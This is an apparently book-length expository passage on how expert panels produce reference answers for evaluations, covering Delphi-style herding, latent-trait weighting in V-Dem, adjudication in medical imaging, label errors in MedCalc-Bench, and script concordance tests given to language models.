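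Private final answers reduce the pressure to give in publicly, but they can't stop a persuasive panelist from convincing people of something false. Almaatouq and colleagues treat ordinary discussion as centralized influence, because some people talk more or persuade better than others. By that reasoning, a dominant speaker acts like the central person in the groups of forty, and may move the panel toward the truth or away from it. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) uses a similar model to explain why experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people do better by talking or by exchanging numbers. Much therefore depends on the facilitator, who has to get quiet panelists to share the relevant facts they know.

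### Results with IDEA

Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, used the protocol to forecast geopolitical events. The protocol performed well compared with an equally weighted pool and a prediction market, where participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The market is a demanding comparison because its traders also learn from each other through prices.

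*Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* examines how discussion affects panelists' independence, again using geopolitical forecasts. Panelists' answers became only modestly less independent, and the groups' accuracy improved enough to make up for it. This is consistent with the formula for correlated errors, in which smaller individual errors can offset somewhat higher correlation.

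The protocol has also worked outside politics. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people with varying expertise made estimates about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The organizers randomly assigned them to eight groups, ran everything remotely, and reported that the protocol improved the judgments. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* recommends it to conservation researchers partly because many other protocols are too expensive or impractical for them.

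These results justify using IDEA, but they are weaker evidence that it works because of the discussion. Panelists who answer twice have more time to think, and those who forecast political events may also have seen more news by the second round. The control groups in Zurich and in the online experiment gained very little from rethinking alone, but they were guessing at fixed facts and had nothing new to look up. A fair test of the discussion would give some panelists the same interval and access to sources, but no contact with each other. People close to the protocol also produced much of the evidence for it, as with Cooke's model.

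### Diagnostics for herding

Any panel that answers more than once can publish its first-round answers with names removed. Readers can then calculate what the reference answer would have been without feedback, and benchmark builders can check whether a model's score depends on which round they use. The first round is the better guide to panelists' uncertainty if they exchanged only numbers, but the second deserves more trust if they exchanged evidence and the organizers publish a summary of it.

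Even first answers may not be fully independent. In the Zurich experiment, they varied less when students were going to see each other's answers. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that students felt uneasy about standing out, although their answers were anonymous.

The panel should also report how far its members moved. Rearranging the formula for revisions gives the weight each panelist put on their own opinion:

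a = (second answer − group value shown) / (first answer − group value shown)

A weight of 1 means the panelist didn't move, and 0 means they adopted the group's value. A negative weight means they overshot it, and a weight above 1 means they moved away from it. In the cardiologist example, the two who changed their answers have a weight of 0. The formula doesn't work for someone who agreed with the group from the start, like the cardiologist who answered 60. For yes-or-no labels, organizers can instead count how many panelists switched to the majority and how many switched away from it.

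Readers can't tell herding from learning just by seeing how experts' answers change between rounds, so the most useful check is a set of calibration questions, whose answers the organizers already know. The panel answers these in both rounds, under the same rules as the target questions, and the organizers publish the spread of the answers and the error of the combined answer for each round. If the spread halves but the error barely changes, readers know to widen the panel's final range on the target questions.

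With enough answers, organizers can also check whether the less accurate panelists moved more. Becker and colleagues measure this with a "revision coefficient". They predict the size of each revision from the panelist's distance to the group value, predict each panelist's error from the same distance, and then correlate what the two predictions leave unexplained. A positive coefficient means that people with larger errors moved more than their distance from the group would suggest. The coefficient was positive on average in all 13 decentralized groups. The two groups with the highest values, 0.47 and 0.46, reduced the error of their means by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations, while the group with the lowest, 0.06, reduced it by only 0.01. One group with a coefficient of 0.31 got slightly worse, so the coefficient is a rough guide even with 40 people. Five panelists and ten calibration questions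 provide only 50 revisions, so a few stubborn people could easily determine the result.

The immigration question has no known correct answer, so a panel can't measure its error. It can publish only its first answers and how they changed between rounds. If most panelists changed their position after seeing the group's average, the final distribution shows what they were willing to endorse once they knew the majority's view. An evaluator who wants to know how expert opinion divides should score models against the first round.

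## Weighting experts without checkable questions in the Varieties of Democracy project

Cooke's weights depend on calibration questions, which some subjects lack. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts how independent a country's judges were in a given year, or how free its citizens were from political killings. Governments hide such killings, and no instrument measures a judge's independence. V-Dem still weights experts by their reliability, which it estimates from patterns of agreement among their ratings.

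*Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 5,000 experts have taken part in the project since 2012. About five rate each country on each question, usually for every year since 1900 or since 2005. They work alone and don't see each other's ratings, so the procedure itself can't cause herding, although the experts may all read the same news.

### Grading raters without an answer key

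The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a simpler model of this kind in 1979. They wanted to combine several clinicians' judgments of the same patients when nobody knew which judgments were right. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current best guesses at the labels as correct, and count how often each rater departs from them. The first guesses can come from a vote. If two of three raters say "yes", "yes" gets a probability of two thirds.
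2. Treat those error rates as correct, and use them to recalculate the probability of each label, so that reliable raters count for more.

The analyst repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

This can work because accurate raters agree with others more often than inaccurate ones do. Suppose three raters label many items, half of which are truly "yes". Rater A is right 90% of the time, B and C are right 60% of the time, and all three err independently. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of cases. A and C also agree in 58%, and B and C in 52%. If a, b and c are the three accuracies, then

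2 × (agreement of A and B) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

and the same holds for the other pairs. That gives three equations for three unknowns, so an analyst who sees only the agreement rates can work back to 90%, 60% and 60%. With two raters there is one equation for two unknowns, and nothing in their disagreements reveals who is at fault. The analyst must also assume that raters do better than chance, because the equations hold equally well if every accuracy is swapped for its opposite.

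Once the accuracies are known, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). This is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for A and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 each for B and C. When B and C agree against A, their combined weight is 0.81, so A's answer wins, whereas a majority vote would choose theirs. The odds in favor of A's answer are 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, so it is 80% likely to be right.

### A hidden scale

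V-Dem's experts mostly choose from ordered categories. For political killings, these run from 0 (systematic killings, typically approved by top leaders) to 4 (none). Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, assume that each country has a true position z on a continuous scale in each year, called a *latent trait* because nobody can observe it directly. An expert perceives z with a random error, whose typical size σ differs between experts. The expert then turns this perception into a category by comparing it with personal thresholds τ. The chance that an expert chooses category k is

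Pr(rating = k) = Φ((τₖ − z)/σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose a country's true position is 1.0, and two careful experts both have a σ of 0.5. The strict expert gives a 4 only if they perceive the country to be above 1.5, while the lenient one gives a 4 if they perceive it to be above 0.5. The strict expert has a 16% chance of giving the country a 4 and the lenient one an 84% chance, although they perceive it equally well. A careless expert with a σ of 2 and the strict threshold would give it a 4 about 40% of the time. That expert would also give a 4 to a much worse country, at −1.0, about 11% of the time, so their 4 is weak evidence of a country's true position.

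The model estimates the countries' positions, the experts' errors and their thresholds together, since each depends on the others. A computer tries many combinations of values and keeps them in proportion to how well they fit the ratings and the model's starting assumptions. V-Dem keeps 1,800 combinations for each question, and computing them can take days. If an expert usually scores one category below their colleagues but moves up and down with them, the model treats the gap mostly as the result of strict thresholds. If an expert's scores rise when everyone else's fall, the model estimates large errors for that expert and gives their ratings little weight.

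Long stable periods could make experts look too reliable. Five experts who give a northern European country the top score every year for 60 years have probably each made one judgment, not 60. The model therefore treats any period in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation.

Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, tested such models on simulated ratings. The models recovered the true positions better than a plain average when experts differed in reliability and strictness, and about as well when they didn't. But the simulation could include only the kinds of error its designers thought of.

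### Overlapping experts and invented countries

Most V-Dem experts rate only one country. If Norway's experts are all strict and Portugal's are all lenient, we can't tell from their ratings alone how much of the gap between the countries is real. To separate real differences from differences in strictness, the model needs experts on different countries to have rated some of the same cases.

Some of this overlap comes from "bridge coders", about 12% of the experts, who rate 2.5 countries each on average over a long period. Another 350 or so have rated several countries for a single date. Many experts don't want to judge countries they know less well, and Pemstein and colleagues found that there was too little overlap to put all countries on one scale.

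Since 2015, V-Dem has therefore also used *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of invented countries. A vignette might describe a state whose police killed two opposition activists in a year and whose government then put the officers on trial. Experts on any country can rate it, because it contains all the facts they need. If one expert gives it a 2 and another a 3, they are probably using the scale differently, since both have the same facts. The model handles a vignette much like any other country, but starts with an estimate of where it falls on the scale, because its writers aimed it at a particular threshold.

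Experts rate vignettes for only a sample of their questions, and they can decline to rate them. Some vignettes are also ambiguous, and V-Dem replaced about the worst-performing 20% in 2018.

The starting assumptions matter more where overlap is missing. Models of this type usually start by assuming that every country is near the middle of the scale. When Pemstein and colleagues tried this for political killings in the Netherlands, the estimate dropped in 2013 and 2014, the only years when all the raters agreed that there had been none. V-Dem now starts from the average of each country's ratings, weighted by how confident the experts said they were, and the model adjusts that average where it has evidence. The result for a poorly connected country is therefore close to a simple average.

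### What the intervals leave out

V-Dem publishes the median of the 1,800 estimates for each country and year, with an interval that contains 68% of them. The interval is wider when there are fewer experts or when they disagree more. For years before 1900, most countries have only one expert. Users accustomed to 95% intervals could easily misread the 68% intervals, because about a third of the true positions should fall outside them even if the model is entirely right. V-Dem carries the uncertainty into its broader indices, such as its electoral democracy index, and also publishes the individual ratings so others can combine them differently.

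The intervals cover only errors that the model allows for. The model assumes that raters are right on average once it adjusts for their thresholds, and Pemstein and colleagues say that it "largely assumes away" other systematic biases. If all the experts on a country make the same mistake, the interval around the wrong answer will be narrow.

### When most raters share an error

Shared mistakes can make these estimates badly wrong, as the earlier example with three raters shows. Suppose B and C are still right only 60% of the time, but they trained at the same hospital and make mostly the same mistakes, so they agree on 90% of items instead of 52%. A still agrees with each of them on 58% of items. The same equations now give estimated accuracies of about 95% for B and C and about 59% for A.

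When B and C agree against A, the model assigns a probability of more than 99% to their answer, but A is right in 85% of those cases. Adding more items wouldn't help, because the agreement rates would stay the same. A majority vote would make the same errors, but it would at least record the 2–1 split.

V-Dem's model is more elaborate but has the same weakness. Coppedge and colleagues note that experts who consistently differ from the rest lose weight. This limits the influence of careless experts, but also of any expert who is the only one to notice something. Marquardt and Pemstein acknowledge that shared errors are hard to fix after the ratings are in. They recommend choosing experts with different biases, though it is also hard to check whether their biases differ.

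On a value question, the model could produce wrong results even if no panelist made a mistake. If most panelists favor admitting more immigrants and a few consistently don't, the model would count the minority's political views as strictness or poor reliability.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In a 2017 *Nature* paper, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to overrule a mistaken majority. Each panelist gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than the panel predicted.

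Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 95% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% say "yes" when it isn't. Suppose also that respondents know both figures and start out thinking the two cases are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, people who lean toward "yes" then put the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 59%, and expect 0.59 × 95% + 0.41 × 65% ≈ 83% of the group to say "yes". People who know the capital is Harrisburg expect fewer "yes" answers, but they realize the mistake is common.

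| Respondents | Share of group | Predicted share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Say "yes" | 65% | 83% |
| Say "no" | 35% | 69% |
| Everyone | 100% | 78% |

The group predicts 78% "yes" and 22% "no", but the actual votes are 65% and 35%. "No" is more popular than predicted, so the method selects it. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. Each person's prediction is a weighted average of the 95% "yes" vote expected if Philadelphia is the capital and the 65% expected if it isn't, so the group's average prediction must be above the true 65%.

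Prelec and his colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, and the prices of artworks. It made about 21% fewer errors than majority vote and about 24% fewer than votes weighted by confidence. Unlike Dawid and Skene's model, it works with a single question because it doesn't estimate each respondent's reliability.

The method suits factual questions with a few possible answers, where some panelists have specialized knowledge and also know what the others probably think. For example, a cardiologist may have read about a new drug interaction and know that most colleagues haven't. If nobody on the panel knows about the interaction, there is no informed minority to identify. On a value question, an answer may be surprisingly popular only because panelists misjudged their colleagues' politics.

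### The dispute over pessimistic experts

V-Dem's average democracy score has fallen modestly since the early 2010s. In 2023 and 2024, political scientists argued over whether democracy had really declined or V-Dem's experts had become more pessimistic. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at indicators that need little judgment, such as whether ruling parties lose elections and whether constitutions limit presidents' terms. Most of these were stable or improving. The main exception was that more journalists were in jail, though fewer were being murdered.

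Andrew Little and Anne Meng suggested in "Measuring Democratic Backsliding" that news coverage of democratic decline might have biased all the experts at once. In that case, the measured change equals the real change plus the change in the shared bias, and the ratings alone can't separate the two. V-Dem's model corrects for experts who are stricter than others but assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time.

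Members of the project replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They conceded that the model probably couldn't adjust if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time, but they doubted that this had happened. They also argued that alternative indicators that count only blatant violations, such as stuffing ballot boxes, may miss a real decline because modern autocrats avoid such violations. Term limits can even suggest improvement during a decline, as when Turkey adopted them while Erdoğan was centralizing power.

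Knutsen and colleagues then looked for indirect signs of bias:

- **Uneven decline.** From 2012 to 2022, electoral democracy scores clearly fell in 32 countries, rose in 11 and showed no significant change in more than 100. This counts against a bias that affects every country equally. But pessimism might have most effect where the evidence is ambiguous, and the scores that fell most often included those for censorship and free expression, which are harder to observe than many features of elections.
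- **Revised ratings.** Experts can change their old scores, and growing pessimism might lead them to lower them. Fewer than 1.4% changed any, and those who did showed no pessimistic pattern. However, an expert who is too harsh about recent years has no particular reason to revise earlier ones.
- **Synchronized changes.** Scores in different countries have not started to move more in step. This test is weaker than it looks, because lowering every country's change by the same amount leaves the spread of changes exactly as it was. It would affect the average change, which is tiny, but so is the decline in dispute.
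- **Disagreement among experts.** The project found little sign that ideology explains it. A bias that all experts share would not produce disagreement in the first place.

The first result makes a uniform bias less plausible, but none of the results rules out a modest one. Outside V-Dem, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues looked for signs of the bias in surveys of academics about American democracy and found none, though they say this isn't a direct test (*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*).

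*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. The researchers asked about half of them for this opinion before asking about their own country, and the rest afterward. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), experts asked about the world first rated their own country's democratic trend 0.04 lower than the others did, but the difference was not significant (95% interval from 0.11 lower to 0.02 higher). Oddly, they also rated the trend in their country's restaurants 0.08 lower, and that difference was significant.

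Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts' general mood does not affect their judgments within their specialty. But the interval for democracy includes an effect as large as the one for restaurants, and a single survey question induces little pessimism compared with ten years of headlines. Their analysis of the actual V-Dem ratings is also less reassuring than they suggest. On a scale from −1 to 1, it predicts a typical change of −0.03 for a panel as pessimistic about the past decade as this one, and +0.04 for an equally optimistic panel. They call this minor, and it is small compared with the differences between countries, but the average change in those ratings from 2012 to 2023 was also only −0.03. Pessimism might not be what lowers the ratings, since experts may be pessimistic because they have watched democracy decline.

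Neither side has shown how much of the decline is real, although Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, say everyone agrees that backsliding is happening in some countries. They also point out that measuring a shift in standards requires some variables that the shift doesn't affect. Calibration questions serve this purpose in Cooke's method, but the two sides disagree about which facts could serve it for democracy.

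The vignettes could help show whether experts' standards have changed, although none of the project's four tests used them. Their wording can stay fixed, so if experts rated the same invented country lower in 2024 than in 2017, their standards would have risen. This check wouldn't detect experts who overestimate real abuses because they read more about them, since a vignette supplies the facts. A benchmark builder whose physicians grade chatbot replies over several years could run the same check by mixing some old replies in with the new ones. It would reveal changes in the physicians' standards, but not a mistake they had made from the start.

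## Adjudicated labels, from eye scans to clinical calculators

Mistakes that only some panelists make are easier to find than shared ones because they cause disagreements that the panel can review. Adjudication means settling these disagreements by discussion or by asking another expert. Medical imaging researchers use it to build reference answers for AI models, and some have measured how much a model's score depends on it.

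### What a majority of specialists missed

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs on a five-point scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. The grade can depend on microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessels that look much like specks of dust on the lens. For *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists independently grade 1,813 usable photographs. The specialists then discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus.

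The consensus graded 210 photographs as moderate or worse. Working alone, the specialists had caught 74%, 75% and 82% of these, with very few false alarms. Their majority vote caught 88% and missed 25. In 22 of those 25 cases, the majority had seen no disease at all, and the specialists discussed the photograph only because one of them dissented. A majority vote of three ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussion caught 84%.

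Discussion changed 113 grades, raising 97 of them. A retina specialist also identified the causes of the 193 differences between the ophthalmologists' majority grade and the consensus. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% and artifacts such as dust for 20%. Majority vote handles oversights badly because two graders who overlook a lesion outvote the one who saw it.

Other changes came about because the specialists found the scale too vague for borderline photographs and agreed on more precise boundaries as they went along. They said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors do in everyday practice. The consensus therefore reflects both a more careful reading of the photographs and stricter definitions, so a grader who disagrees with it hasn't necessarily overlooked anything.

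The procedure can't catch a lesion that all three specialists missed, because they discussed only their disagreements. If their misses were independent, all three would miss a lesion in about 1% of diseased eyes. Faint lesions are hard for anyone to see, so the real share is probably higher.

### How the reference changed the score

Krause and colleagues scored the same models against both the majority vote and the consensus. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) for moderate or worse disease. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen photograph showing moderate or worse disease than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't.

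| Model | Against majority vote | Against adjudicated consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original, with higher-resolution images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Improved | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The two weaker models score better against the less careful reference, probably because they missed some of the same faint lesions as the majority and those misses counted as correct. The original model's input images were so small that a microaneurysm could fill a single pixel or less.

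The choice of reference also affects how much progress a developer sees. The final set of improvements raised the AUC by 0.008 against the majority vote and by 0.026 against the consensus. Some of the larger gain may come from the model learning the panel's conventions, since the developers had tuned it on 3,737 other photographs with adjudicated grades.

Label errors can also lower a score. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability a, a share e of the labels is wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent. Then

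measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 10% of labels wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 99% of the time scores 89.2%. Both scores are well below the models' true accuracy, and the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 3.2. But a model that reproduced every label error would score 100% while being right only 90% of the time.

### Two panels read the same X-rays

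In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) moved adjudication online and ran it with two separate panels. The panels, one of four American radiologists and one of five, looked for six findings in 1,100 chest X-rays from India. Three randomly chosen members of each panel read each image.

The three readers first labeled the image independently. If they disagreed about a finding, or about details such as its location or severity, they began a round of discussion. In each round the readers took turns in a random order. Each saw the others' labels and written comments, but not their names, then labeled the image again and added comments. The discussion stopped when all three agreed, or after two rounds. One panel continued for up to three more rounds to see whether they helped. A majority vote settled whatever remained. Nobody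 had to be online at the same time, which matters to people with clinics to run. (Retina specialists who adjudicate remotely can also reach consensus faster if they grade specific features of the eye as well as its overall severity.)

The panels never communicated with each other, so their agreement shows how reproducible the labels are. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the panels. In the fourth column, a panel counts as reporting a finding if any of its three readers saw it.

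| Finding | Single readers | Majority votes | Any reader | After adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Most of the improvement over single readers comes from voting. Adjudication adds a lot only for fractures and edema, and for fractures the "any reader" rule does just as well without discussion. When readers disagreed about a fracture, it was almost always because someone had missed it, and they generally accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. With edema, they disagreed about how much fluid counts. Agreement on nodules fell, mainly because one panel was more willing to answer "hedge", which the researchers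 counted as a positive finding.

Two rounds of adjudication resolved 88% of the disagreements within the panels. But a second panel of equally qualified radiologists often chose different labels, so agreement within one panel made its labels look more certain than they were. After adjudication, only the labels for enlarged hearts and fractures passed the minimum alpha of 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues set for their political labels. Duggan and colleagues had no independent evidence of which panel was right.

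### Whether the most insistent expert wins

A senior or stubborn panelist could wear the others down in discussion, and experiments on conformity give reason to worry about this. In the eye study, one specialist's first grades matched the final consensus more closely than those of the other two (a weighted kappa of 0.91, against 0.82 and 0.80). This specialist may have been the best grader or the most persuasive one, and we can't tell which from the consensus. Similarly, the dissenters in the 22 photographs may have been observant or stubborn. An appeal to expert intuition carries less weight there, though, because a dissenter can point to a lesion and the others can look at it.

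The X-ray panels provide a better test, because a forceful reader can't influence a panel they aren't on. If personality had decided the labels, discussion would have made each panel more unanimous without bringing the two panels closer together. Discussion did bring them closer on fractures and edema. On the other four findings, agreement between the panels hardly rose or even fell, so forceful readers may have decided those labels. The readers were also anonymous, so the result doesn't show that discussion works when everyone knows who is senior.

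Organizers can check whether one panelist dominates by keeping the first labels and counting how often each panelist's label prevailed in a dispute. If one panelist nearly always wins, the organizers can give an outside expert a sample of the disputes, with the written reasons but no names.

### Recomputing MedCalc-Bench

Most medical calculations have a right answer, so researchers can use them to see how many errors a set of reference answers can contain. The LACE score, for example, estimates a patient's risk of returning to the hospital. A patient scores 11 for a four-day stay (4 points), an emergency admission (3), other illnesses worth 2 points, and two recent emergency visits (2).

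MedCalc-Bench tests whether language models can work out such scores from a patient's notes. Its makers had GPT-4 extract the facts from each note, wrote scripts to calculate the answers, and reviewed the 1,047 test questions by hand. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 27% of the test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin, and one script counted part of a coma score twice.

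The researchers looked for errors in three steps:

1. Five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each answer and its derivation. At least four of the five objected to 279 answers. A physician examined seven of these and agreed with every objection.
2. Five new runs calculated each answer from the note without seeing the original. They agreed well enough to give a new label in 887 cases. It differed from the original by more than 5% in 220 cases, and in another 66 the note didn't support any answer.
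3. Three physicians recalculated 50 of these 286 disputed answers, one physician per case, without seeing either label. They agreed with the new label 37 times and with the original 10 times.

The first two steps produced similar totals, but this is weak confirmation because the same AI model did both and could have repeated its mistakes. The physicians' results are stronger evidence, although a second physician might have disagreed with some of them.

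Four leading models of the time scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels on the 887 questions. Against the corrected labels they scored 16 to 23 points higher. One might suspect that they were merely agreeing with another AI model, but the physicians' answers suggest that most of the increase is real. If the 50 cases are typical of the 286, and the 601 undisputed labels are right, a model that always gave the physician's answer would score about 74% against the original labels and 92% against the new ones. (The 50 may not be typical, because the researchers favored large disagreements.)

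Wrong labels also harm training. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on the original labels and another on recomputed ones. Late in training, the first copy averaged 38% on the 50 physician-checked questions and the second averaged 52%.

Anyone with the notes and the formulas could have found these errors, but researchers used the benchmark for more than a year before this audit. The 27% figure shows how many errors can remain after manual review and wide use, but it doesn't estimate how often physicians err, because GPT-4 and scripts produced the labels. When a panel decides whether a chatbot's reply was cautious enough, nobody can recalculate the answer, so a similar number of errors could go unnoticed indefinitely.

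### Blind adjudication in EngTrace

EngTrace, an engineering benchmark, avoids this problem for its answers because code generates each problem and calculates the result and every intermediate value. People still have to judge whether the steps in a model's solution are sound, and the benchmark's developers needed such judgments to test their automatic grader. In *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), fifteen experts, three for each branch of engineering, labeled 300 solutions step by step. They wrote a reason for each of the 1,042 "incorrect" labels they gave, and relabeled some solutions without seeing their first labels. The 255 steps on which they disagreed then went to blind adjudication.

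Agreement among the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.966 on final answers, 0.880 on whether a solution reached the required intermediate values, and 0.781 on individual steps. When experts repeated their own labeling, they agreed with themselves at 0.828, only slightly more than they agreed with colleagues on steps. This suggests that many of the disagreements came from lapses of attention rather than differences in standards.

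The developers also tested the experts who approved the 150 templates behind the problems. They planted four faulty templates in each branch's batch, and all fifteen experts rejected all four in their batch. These errors serve much the same purpose as Cooke's calibration questions, although they show only that reviewers notice wrong numbers, not unclear questions.

In the first round, 22 of the real templates each received at least one rejection. A majority vote would have passed seven of them. Instead, the developers revised the templates where the objection was valid and sent all 22 back to the same experts, who solved a new problem from each by hand before voting again. After six rounds of review, the experts had unanimously approved every template.

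### Arbitrating, dropping and reporting disputes

When two experts disagree, many studies call in a third instead of having the two discuss it. In *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), two doctors scored each response independently. If they differed by more than 10 points on any item, a more senior doctor decided or all three met.

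Suppose two graders assign yes-or-no labels, each is right 80% of the time, and they err independently. They agree on the right label for 64% of items, agree on the wrong one for 4%, and split on 32%. If an arbiter who is also right 80% of the time decides the splits, about 90% of the final labels are right. This matches a majority vote of three such graders, but the arbiter reads only about a third of the items. With an arbiter who is right 95% of the time, about 94% of the final labels are right.

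A third arbiter is therefore enough when a careful expert can see or calculate the answer and the first two graders rarely make the same mistake. When they do make the same mistake, they agree, so the item never reaches the arbiter. This problem is more serious when one of the graders is the model under test. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, if an image had not gone to adjudication and the algorithm and a human grader agreed on its severity, their grade became the reference, so any mistake they shared counted as correct for both.

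Dropping disputed items tends to make a test easier. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* excluded any eye to which three ophthalmologists gave three different grades. Ye and colleagues left out the 160 questions on which their runs did not agree. A model that scored 85% on the other 887 could have scored from 72% to 87% on the full set. It is reasonable to drop an item for a defect that nobody can repair, such as a corrupted image, as long as the benchmark reports how many it dropped. If a patient's note lacks a necessary value, the item can stay, with "cannot be calculated" as the right answer.

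Some disputes should be resolved by clarifying the question. For a patient taking 100 mg of methadone a day, older American guidance gives an equivalent morphine dose of 1,200 mg, while current guidance gives 470 mg. Some states still seem to follow the older guidance. An arbiter could choose one of the two answers, but it would be fairer to name the guideline in the question.

Experts sometimes still disagree about an item when they have the same information, understand the question the same way, and have heard each other's reasons. This often happens when they have to decide whether a faint shadow on an X-ray counts as a nodule. The benchmark should mark these items as disputed, publish how the experts split, and give each model's score with and without them.

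## The script concordance test and answer keys that keep disagreement

Some radiologists will still disagree about a faint shadow after discussing it, and an answer key with one label per item then marks some of them wrong. The *script concordance test*, a medical school test that Bernard Charlin and colleagues described in 2000, instead gives some credit for every answer that a panelist chose and more credit for popular answers.

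The script concordance test takes its name from a theory in cognitive psychology. Doctors are thought to store what they know about an illness in "scripts" that link it to its signs and treatments, and to use these scripts to judge what each new fact about a patient means. The test compares an examinee's answers on such judgments with those of experienced doctors.

### A hypothesis and a new finding

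Sibert, Darmoni and colleagues (2005), in *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test*, built a version for French urologists. In one vignette, a 25-year-old man has fallen off a motorcycle and hit his pubis. His vital signs are normal, and an X-ray shows a fractured pelvis. The first item asks what happens to the hypothesis of a ruptured urethra if the doctor then finds urethral bleeding. Another asks what happens to the hypothesis of a ruptured bladder if the patient has urinated since the accident. Examinees answer on a five-point scale:

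- −2: the hypothesis is almost eliminated
- −1: it becomes less probable
- 0: the finding has no effect on it
- +1: it becomes more probable
- +2: it can only be this hypothesis

Similar scales cover investigations and treatments. Each item stands alone, so an examinee has to forget the bleeding before answering the next one.

Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, advise test writers to choose cases that even experts couldn't settle with the facts given. They also insist that an answer of 0 means the finding is irrelevant, not "I don't know". A novice will find that judgment hard to make.

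### Partial credit

Each panelist takes the test alone, under the same conditions as the examinees. In *aggregate scoring*, the credit for an answer is the number of panelists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If 6 of 10 panelists choose +1, 3 choose +2 and 1 chooses 0, then +1 earns 6/6 = 1 point, +2 earns 3/6 = 0.5 and 0 earns 1/6 ≈ 0.17. The other two answers earn nothing. The final score is the average credit per item, as a percentage.

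The panelists would average only 77% on that item, or 70% if each were scored against the other nine. The second figure is the fairer comparison with examinees, whose answers don't contribute to the key. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the answers were wrong, and any comparison between a model and the doctors on the panel should score each doctor against a key that excludes their own answers.

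Fournier and colleagues keep questions that split the experts, which most test designers would discard, because these questions separate experienced examinees from inexperienced ones better than questions on which the panel agrees. They regard very wide disagreement as noise, however, and include some questions with clear answers. Their argument depends on the inference, which they state openly, that agreeing with the panel indicates good reasoning. If six of the ten doctors overrate a finding, an examinee who overrates it too gets full marks.

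### Language models take the test

McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, turned the test into a benchmark. They gathered 750 questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, and scored models against the expert panels' answers. They compared the models' scores with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors training in a specialty) and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have finished that training).

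Their first paper covered four models, and the version published in *NEJM AI* later that year covered ten. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes the journal version. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored highest, at 67.8%. GPT-4o, which doesn't, scored 63.9%, ahead of three other reasoning models: o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek R1 (55.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (52.1%). Models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not match senior residents or attending physicians.

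The reasoning models chose the extreme ratings, −2 and +2, too often, and models often failed to recognize findings that should have left a hypothesis unchanged. McCoy and colleagues called this "striking overconfidence". According to the summary, training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty, but this is hard to reconcile with the first-place score of o3, a reasoning model.

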